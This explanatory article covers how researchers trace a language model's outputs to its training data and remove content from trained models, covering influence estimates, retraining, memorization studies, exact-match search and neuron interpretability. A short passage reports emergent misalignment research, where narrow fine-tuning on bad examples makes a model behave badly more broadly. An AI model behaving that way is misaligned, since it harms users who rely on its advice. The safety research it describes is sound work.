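# Tracing a model's output to its training data, and removing content from a trained model

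## What does it mean to say where a generated passage came from?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it with an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit a very large collection of documents, rather than writing the prediction rules by hand. Two fields study how the trained model relates to those documents. Training data attribution estimates how much each document contributed to something the model does. Machine unlearning aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain documents. Both fields are young. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) credits Cao and Yang with coining "unlearning" in 2015. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues,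 2025) dates the surge of work on attribution to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang, who adapted a statistical tool from the 1970s.

Suppose a model writes the sentence "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney." Someone who asks where it came from may want any of three things. The first is the training documents that contain the same words, or at least state the same fact, which are found by matching text. The second is the documents that had a causal influence, meaning that without them the model would have been less likely to write the sentence. The third is the mechanism, meaning the parts of the network that turned the prompt into the name "Walt Disney".

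The documents that influenced this sentence are at least partly known. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 365 million passages of web text and ranked every passage by its estimated influence on the answer "Walt Disney". The top passage was a piece of local history about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. It mentions neither Disneyland nor Disney, so a search for matching words would be unlikely to rank it first, but it also links a place to the person it is named after. Chang and colleagues report that some influential passages seem to strengthen the model's general expectations about a type of relation, or about common names, without stating the fact. The ranking is an estimate, though, and it sometimes clearly fails. For the answer that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the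 top passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

### What training does to a model

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the model uses to compute these probabilities. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the token that actually followed. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. For example, if the text "Disneyland is named after" is followed by "Walt", and the model gave "Walt" a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. If the probability were 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11.

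Training is a long series of small corrections. The software takes a batch of passages, computes the loss on them, and works out the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the weights change. It then moves every weight a little way against the gradient:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L$$

This is one gradient step, where θ is all the weights, *L* is the loss and η is the step size. Training on a passage about Gerlaw City updates the same weights as training on a passage about Disneyland, so either can change the probability of "Walt".

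Developers usually train models in stages. Pretraining, by far the largest stage, uses a broad collection of text. Fine-tuning then continues on a smaller, more selective set, such as example conversations. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts the full training data of one open model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, at about 4.6 trillion tokens, of which the final stages after pretraining supplied only 1.6 billion.

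A model's weights stay fixed after training. When someone types a prompt, the network passes it through successive layers, each of which uses its own weights to compute new numbers from the ones it receives. These new numbers are called activations, and they differ from one prompt to the next. Training documents affect the model by changing its weights, and researchers can observe the mechanism behind a particular output by examining the activations.

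### The leave-one-out effect

Causal influence has an exact definition. Let *D* be the training set and *A* the training procedure, so that *A(D)* is the trained model. Let *f* be some measurable piece of behaviour, such as the probability of "Walt Disney" after the Disneyland prompt. The leave-one-out effect of document *i* is then

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(A(D))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(A(D \setminus \{i\}))\big]$$

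The formula compares models trained on all the documents with models trained from scratch without document *i*. A positive value means that the document made the behaviour more likely. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over many training runs. The average is necessary because the starting weights and the order of the documents are random, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. A single pair of runs would not be enough to separate the effect of removing the document from chance.

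Some examples have a very large effect. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a picture of a cat labeled "chair". An image classifier trained on this picture can learn to repeat the label, while one trained without it would never guess "chair". The difference between their probabilities of giving that label is one formal measure of memorization. A well-known fact is the opposite case. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that dozens of differently worded articles may state that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. If any one of them is removed, the others still teach the fact, so each article can have an effect near zero even if the model would not know the fact if all of them were removed. Researchers therefore also apply the definition to groups of documents. The answer then depends on which group they choose. The writer of one article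 and the owner of a large archive can ask about the same sentence and get different, correct answers.

Measuring the effect directly is possible only for small models. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on a faster attribution method, measures it for 50 training examples. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 more that each left out a different one of those examples, with the same starting weights and data order, for a total of 2,550 training runs. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later open model with 32 billion weights, puts a single development run at about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. At that price, 2,550 runs would cost about $7 billion and measure the effect of only 50 documents out of billions.

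Chang and colleagues therefore used a substitute that takes little compute. They gave the finished model one more gradient step on a single passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. For 5,415 facts, they compared the passages their influence method selected with those selected by BM25, a standard text-search score based on shared words. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact. Its mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if such a passage always came first, was 0.687, against 0.338 for the influence method. But the influence method's passages raised the probability of the right answer more, by 2.11% on average against 0.83% for BM25's.

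This is the best quantitative evidence that matching and influence differ, but an extra step at the end of training measures only what a passage can still add, not what the model would have lacked without it. A page that states a fact plainly may have mattered early in training but add little once the model already predicts the fact. Chang and colleagues also found that the two rankings became more similar as models grew and trained on more text, though they did not converge.

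### Retraining as the common standard

The same standard applies to removal. If a publisher wants a set of documents removed from a model, the surest way is to discard the model and train a new one on everything else. An unlearning method tries to produce an equivalent model for much less money. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term "machine unlearning" should apply only to this goal of making the changed model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the documents. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) also calls the retrained model the "de facto gold standard", despite the different priority stated in its title.

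Attribution methods are meant to predict how a model would behave if it were retrained without certain data, and unlearning methods are meant to produce a model that behaves that way. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) used attribution to predict the outputs of an image classifier retrained without the unwanted pictures, then fine-tuned the existing classifier until its outputs matched the prediction.

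Simpler tests of removal can mislead. A model that refuses every question about Disneyland will pass a test that checks only for silence, even if its weights still hold information about it. A properly retrained model may well answer some of the questions correctly, because the remaining documents contain the same information. Retraining removes only what depended on the deleted documents. Someone who wants a whole subject gone needs to compare against a model that never trained on any document about it. Researchers have not settled on names for these two goals. Triantafillou and colleagues would call the second "unlearning" and the deletion of particular documents "untraining", which is nearly the reverse of what Yoon and colleagues propose.

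Retraining on the same data can also produce different models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that models trained in the same stages but in a different order end up with different internal states and behaviour. "The retrained model" is therefore a well-defined standard only if someone fixes the order of training along with the data.

### Looking inside the network

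Text search and retraining don't show how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might first work out the state and then its capital.

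To find out, the researchers built a more readable approximation of the network out of features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. In this approximation, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which in turn helped to produce "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step through Texas therefore helps cause the answer, although a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside it. The experiment does not identify the documents from which the model learned that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers also estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

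People in all these fields use the word "attribution". *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds: attribution to training data, to internal components, and to the input. The last concerns which words of the prompt mattered most.

### The links under a chatbot's answer

Many chatbots now search the web while they answer and link to what they found. *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay by Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan for Creative Commons, describes how this works in Anthropic's Claude. The system splits the retrieved material into chunks, gives each chunk an identifier, and cites the chunks that support the claims in its answer. Readers can check the cited sources, and the cited sites may get visitors. However, the essay also cites a study in which more than 30%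 of answers from leading search-enabled models had no attribution.

When a system links to a page it has just read, that page may never have been in its training data. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls a source corroborative if it supports the output and contributive if it influenced the model to produce it. If a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres, a NASA fact sheet corroborates the figure whether or not the model ever trained on it. Some uses call for both kinds of source. A lawyer with a machine-drafted document needs to know that it agrees with local law, and may also need to know which earlier documents it borrows from.

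OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues built for the OLMo models, searches the training data for stretches of text that appear word for word in a model's finished answer. For the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", it displays training documents that contain them. This differs from a chatbot's citation feature, with which it is easily confused, because a chatbot's links may not lead to training documents. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the documents OLMoTrace displays as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true.

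### Who asks, and for what

Developers want attribution for debugging. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 of their model's answers to factual questions that had been marked wrong, and found that 28.5% had a supporting passage among the top-ranked training texts. Many of these answers were actually correct. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom and the answer key placed it in Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park.

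Safety researchers look for the data behind harmful behaviour. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that influence scores can identify training examples that raise or lower the rate of misaligned behaviour. The researchers confirmed this by retraining, but they could not say how the influential examples differed from the rest.

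Writers, artists and publishers want credit, and some want payment. A link can credit a page that a chatbot has just retrieved. Paying for training data would require some measure of how much the data contributed, and Deng and colleagues count this "data economy" among the main applications of attribution. Other people want their material removed. Yoon and colleagues list the usual grounds for such requests: the right to be forgotten in European privacy law, copyright suits such as *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, and the rules companies must follow for the data they hold.

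## Why do the weights not record their sources?

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that each training step updates millions or billions of parameters. Documents therefore don't each change a separate portion of the weights, which makes it much harder to credit a writer or delete an archive.

### How a document changes a weight matrix

A network stores its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A linear layer multiplies a list of numbers *x*, called a vector, by a matrix *W* to produce another vector, *y* = *Wx*. During training, the layer receives one input vector for each token in a passage.

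The training software then works backwards from the loss. For each token it finds the output gradient *g*, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each number in *y* rose slightly. The gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product of *g* and *x*, a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is *g*ᵢ times *x*ⱼ. With *g* = (0.5, −1) and *x* = (1, 2), for example:

$$g\,x^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

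A document's update to the matrix is a sum of such tables, one for each token position *t*, scaled by the step size η:

$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t g_t\, x_t^{\top}$$

Each term combines the layer's input with the correction needed to its output, and the formula uses nothing else about the document. After adding the update to *W*, the software normally discards the update, so the finished matrix contains only the sum of the starting values and all the updates.

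Many different sets of updates have the same total. Suppose a two-by-two layer starts at zero. Documents A and B add the two matrices on the left below, or else documents C and D add the two on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

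Both pairs produce the identity matrix, so a layer trained on A and B has the same weights, and gives the same outputs, as one trained on C and D. Even someone who knew that these four documents were the only candidates could not tell from the matrix which two the layer was trained on. Infinitely many other pairs have the same sum.

A real matrix is much larger, but so is the number of updates. Any 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can be written as a sum of at most 4,096 outer products, but each of the 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct supplies its own. The missing information can't be recovered from the weights alone, but a developer who kept the documents, their order and the random settings could in principle repeat the training and log each update.

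Researchers can still split a finished matrix into outer products of their own choosing. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2 in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They ranked the components by curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends, on average, when the weights change in a given direction. They then compared how strongly the components responded to ordinary text and to memorized passages. A passage from the training data counted as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens of it, reproduced the next 48. In one layer, the half of the components with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized passages, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

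The weights contain a trace of memorization, but only in aggregate. For any one memorized passage, the loss curves sharply in some direction, but that direction differs between passages, so these directions look flat when the loss is averaged over many passages. The method can separate recitation from other kinds of processing, but its components do not correspond to documents.

### Order and interaction

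Even a complete log of the updates would not give each document's contribution, because every update depends on the ones before it. The software computes both *g* and *x* with the current weights.

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. Document P moves the weight halfway from its current value to 1, and document Q moves it halfway to 3. If P comes first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If Q comes first, it goes to 1.5 and then down to 1.25. The order of the documents changes both the final weight and whether P raises or lowers it.

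The leave-one-out effect also differs from the log. Training on P and then Q gives 1.75, and training on Q alone gives 1.5, so P's leave-one-out effect is 0.25, although the log shows that P added 0.5. P's update left Q with less to correct, so Q's update was 0.25 smaller, which offset half of what P had added.

Developers of large models generally use optimizers such as Adam, which scale each weight's update according to the gradients of previous steps. A document can therefore also affect how far the weights move when the model trains on later documents, even ones on unrelated subjects.

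The contributions also mix because a network applies non-linear functions between its matrices. The output of these functions is not proportional to their input. For example, a unit might output nothing until its input exceeds 1, and then output the excess. If training on document R raises the input by 0.6 and training on document S raises it by another 0.6, the input reaches 1.2 and the unit outputs 0.2. Removing either document brings the output to zero. Each document therefore has a leave-one-out effect of 0.2, and the two effects add up to twice the output. One could give R and S half the credit each, but someone has to choose that rule, because nothing in the network determines how to split the credit.

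### How much the weights can hold

The weights are also too few to store the training text, let alone notes on where it came from. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this storage limit. They trained GPT-type models on sequences of random tokens. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. The researchers calculated how many bits each model had stored, and enlarged the dataset until that total stopped rising.

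The amount the models could memorize levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits of computer memory instead of 16 raised this capacity only from 3.51 bits to 3.83. When trained on real text, models memorized individual passages until they had filled their capacity. With still more data, they memorized less and relied more on general patterns.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights could hold about 115 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. Spread over 4.6 trillion training tokens, that is one bit for every 40 tokens. If every document were 1,000 tokens long, there would be 4.6 billion documents. Each would get 25 bits, but a unique serial number for each would take about 32. The model could not store even the serial numbers, and it also has to store everything it has learned about language. This estimate is rough because the largest model in the study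 had only 1.5 billion weights, but the capacity would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

Documents vary widely around the average. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, and Merullo and colleagues cite research that found substantial recitation even in ordinary chatbot conversations. Even a recited passage has no label identifying its source. A model that reproduces a news story may have been trained on the newspaper's own page, on twenty copies of it elsewhere, or on both.

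Duplicate documents make it even harder to assign credit. Suppose a weight starts at 0, and each of three identical documents moves it half of the remaining distance to 1. They add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, for a total of 0.875. In a log of these updates, the first copy's contribution would be four times the third's, though swapping the two would change nothing. Training without any one copy would bring the weight to 0.75, so each copy has a leave-one-out effect of 0.125. These three effects sum to 0.375, less than half of the total. Such redundancy is one reason an output may have no single source. Dai and Gifford (2026) argue this in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, using image generators they built from separately trained parts.

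### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

For several years many researchers thought it was hopeless to work out what single neurons in a finished network do, even without asking which documents shaped them. These neurons are the hidden units of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of matrices that most language models have in every layer. Each neuron computes one number, its activation. The network multiplies the activation by a fixed vector belonging to the neuron and adds the result to the residual stream, the running set of numbers that passes from layer to layer (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

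Many neurons appeared to respond to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. The best-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), recalls two measurements from 2023. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

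The leading explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons was superposition, the theory that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes of polysemanticity.

With two neurons, for example, activations can be drawn as a point on a flat sheet, with one axis for each neuron. Only two directions on the sheet can be fully independent, but five concepts could point to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions would be 72 degrees apart, so fully activating one concept would also register at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a network that might read "dog" and "heart" active together as "apple".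 Such mistakes are rare if only a few concepts are active at a time. More neurons also help, because two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03. The essay also describes a very small network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

If networks work like this, studying one neuron at a time reveals little. A network can overlap its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so the mixture in any one neuron is close to arbitrary. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split the mixed activity into more readable features.

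### The return to neurons

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to build the case for superposition and argues that the case rested on a misreading. InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with the same size and training data but later improvements in architecture, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In Cammarata's view, poor design had made the deep layers messy, and weak tools made them look worse.

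Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures can be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These audits are preliminary, and Cammarata says the estimate depends on how one counts weak activations and defines one job.

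In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a firmer test. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of what neurons do. Using a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who are outside Goodfire, had reached a compatible result. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

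*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. Earlier studies had mostly examined which inputs make a neuron fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, looks like an arbitrary mixture when judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The 1% figure does not imply that a neuron always has the same role, since it could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

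Responses to Cammarata's essay have been divided. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch. In the same report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

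A more specific objection concerns scale. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron had a clear description, a full account of a single predicted token in the largest model would involve hundreds of thousands of them. The claim that individual neurons are readable, which inneratom-ai has yet to test, could still be true, but the number of neurons involved limits how much a reader would gain from it.

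Even if the neurons were readable, superposition could still exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much interference.

### Readable neurons and unlabelled documents

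If Cammarata is broadly right, researchers could study how a model produces "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney" by examining its neurons directly, without first training a second network to translate them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Descriptions of these neurons might suggest what to look for in the training text.

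Descriptions of neurons would not identify the training documents. The "John" neuron contributes to answers about both computer security and the Bible, but its description does not show which texts the model learned either fact from. More complete descriptions would not help, as very small networks show. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks that learn logical formulas such as "these four inputs are all true, or those four are". The researchers can read the parts of the formula directly from the first layer's weights. But many different training examples satisfy the same part of a formula, and the weights do not show which of them the network trained on.

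The outer-product formula explains why. Each row of a neuron layer's input matrix holds the weights of one neuron. With plain gradient steps, row *i* ends up as

$$w_i = w_i^{(0)} - \eta \sum_t g_{t,i}\, x_t$$

where the first term is the row's starting value and the sum runs over every token in training. Any token with a non-zero gradient for that neuron has changed its weights, whatever the document was about.

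In the two-by-two example, the first row of the finished matrix is (1, 0). A neuron with these weights has a clear function: it responds to the first input and ignores the second. Document A could have supplied the whole row. Alternatively, document C could have added (½, ½) and document D (½, −½), and their contributions to the second weight cancelled out.

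## When can a passage be traced by searching the training text?

The weights contain no record of their sources, so the most direct way to trace a passage is to search the training documents for its words. This requires a copy of the training data and an index, a data structure for searching text quickly.

### Exact matches in trillions of tokens

OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), covers 3.2 billion documents, far too many to read through for every answer. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes the search engine that makes searching them feasible. The engine uses a suffix array, an old idea from computer science.

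A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end. The string "aabaca" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are "a", "aabaca", "abaca", "aca", "baca" and "ca". The suffix array lists where each one starts: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Wherever a phrase occurs, a suffix begins with that phrase, and alphabetical order puts all such suffixes side by side. To find them, the software looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats this on that half. Searching 4.6 trillion entries this way takes a little over 40 steps.

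The list also gives the longest partial match for a phrase that never occurs in the text. For example, "abad" is not in "aabaca", but alphabetically it would fall between the suffixes "abaca" and "aca". No other suffix shares a longer beginning with "abad" than these two neighbours do, so the longest match is "aba", the start of "abaca". OLMoTrace runs this lookup from each word of the model's answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. The index takes seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, and can stay on disk.

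Most matches are common phrases. To find the more distinctive ones, Liu and colleagues multiply the frequencies of all the tokens in each match, which gives long matches with rare words the lowest scores. They keep the lowest-scoring matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieve up to ten documents for each. In their test, the search took 4.46 seconds on average for answers averaging 458 tokens.

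The user sees the answer with the matching stretches highlighted, next to a panel of excerpts from the documents that contain them. Brighter highlights mark documents that seem more relevant to the whole conversation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) shows an answer about the singer Celine Dion in which one matching stretch is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". It runs from Dion's birthplace into the start of the next clause, so two writers would be unlikely to produce it independently.

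Matches can help developers find mistakes in their data. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) reports that a 13-billion-weight OLMo model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the wrong date in examples from a later training stage, and Ai2 removed such dates from the data for its 32-billion-weight model. This explanation is plausible because text collected by the end of 2022 is unlikely to mention a model with knowledge up to August 2023.

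Other matches are too generic to identify a source. The programmer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, and the output falsely called him a co-founder of the AI company Cohere. Willison (2025) reports in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* that none of the documents OLMoTrace displayed looked relevant. One of them, about a different person, matched the output on the words "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", a phrase that thousands of biographies could have supplied.

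### How often models repeat their training text

An exact search can find a source only if the model repeats some of its training text. Researchers usually test for this in much the same way as Merullo and colleagues, by giving a model the start of a training passage and checking whether its next 50 tokens match the passage. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that a model with 6 billion weights had memorized at least 1% of its training data by this kind of test.

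"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" reports that the rate at which a model reproduces training passages rises with the size of the model, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and the length of the prompt. In a sample weighted towards repeated passages, the 6-billion-weight model reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. To check that larger models were not simply better at guessing, the paper also tested GPT-2 models, which had trained on different data, on the same passages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them.

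Model size alone does not determine how much a model memorizes. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports large differences between model families, and lower rates for Olmo 3 than for OLMo 2 models of the same size. The amount of other training data also matters. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without a set of inserted passages. It reports that a model memorizes a passage less when the passage makes up a smaller share of its training data, an effect it describes as dilution.

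Estimates of how much training text language models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). They vary partly because definitions of memorization differ. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data. When the model always chose the most probable token, it reproduced 0.61% of the passages exactly. The figure rose to 2.57% when they counted every passage that the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing with at most five token edits. These rates don't measure how often a model's everyday answers copy training text, because the tests start by giving the model a real passage.

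### When a match is a coincidence

A model can also produce the words of a document it was not trained on, because they are predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by testing OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the data was collected.

The model reproduced 10-token continuations for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new passages. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have a copy in the training data. A 10-token match is therefore weak evidence of memorization, but a 50-token match is rarely due to chance.

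A long match can still point to the wrong document. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's Phi 4 on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but it gave high probabilities to a few passages in this one. Those passages were quotations from the King James Bible, a speech by Barack Obama and other widely copied texts. Someone who searched only a collection of books might have traced them to Coates's book.

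### Whole books

That experiment was a check on a much larger study of 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Average rates are a poor guide to any one book, so the researchers measured each book from beginning to end. They took a 100-token window about every ten characters and calculated the probability that the model would follow the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. This requires only the model's probabilities for the book's actual text, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

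A window counted as memorized if the model gave its 50-token continuation a probability of at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard, because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one memorized continuation.

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, with some exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, the collection of pirated books that contains all 200 books studied. Yet its coverage was about 96% for the first *Harry Potter* novel and 49% for *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size from other companies, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, covered 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*. Every model covered less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

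The results also depend on prompt length. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A low figure may therefore just mean that the test failed to extract text the model had stored.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues replaced the fixed 0.1% threshold with a comparison. They paired each book with a newer one by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training data was collected, and measured the probability the model gave to the most predictable 50 tokens of the newer book's own prose. For the 70B model, these probabilities were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Much of what a model memorizes may never appear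 in an answer, where a text search could find it. The model showed almost no sign of having memorized another book, *Killer Instinct*, even though it was in the training data.

### Searching for paraphrases

Small changes of wording can make an exact search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens its mean reciprocal rank was about 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method. Each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many programs share.

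The text-search score BM25 tolerates such interruptions because it ignores word order. OLMoTrace uses it only to rank documents that already contain an exact match, but a search engine can apply it to a whole collection. In its usual form, the score of document *d* for query *q* is

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f\,(k+1)}{f+k\,(1-b+b\,\ell_d/\bar{\ell})}$$

where *f* is the number of times word *w* occurs in the document. IDF(*w*) is larger for words that appear in few documents, so "Gerlaw" counts for more than "city". The ratio of the document's length ℓ_d to the average length keeps long documents from winning merely because they contain more words. The constant *b* sets how much length matters, and *k* limits the benefit of repetition. With *k* = 1.5 and a document of average length, five occurrences of a word count for less than twice as much as one. However,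 a document that says "physician" gets no credit for a query that says "doctor".

Embedding search can connect a passage to training text with a similar meaning. It uses a separate neural network that turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, and is trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The search then ranks training documents by the angle between their vectors and the passage's. But two texts on the same subject may have similar vectors even if only one contains the fact in question.

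Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier of Microsoft designed a test for this problem in *DataDignity* (2026). They had language models write FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and other subjects. For each article they also made paraphrases, which counted as correct sources, and decoys that kept the topic and much of the wording but removed or altered the key facts. They trained nine open-weight models further on this text and asked them short questions about it. Some questions were plain, and others were disguised, for example by replacing the important words with unrelated ones or by phrasing the question in a roundabout way.

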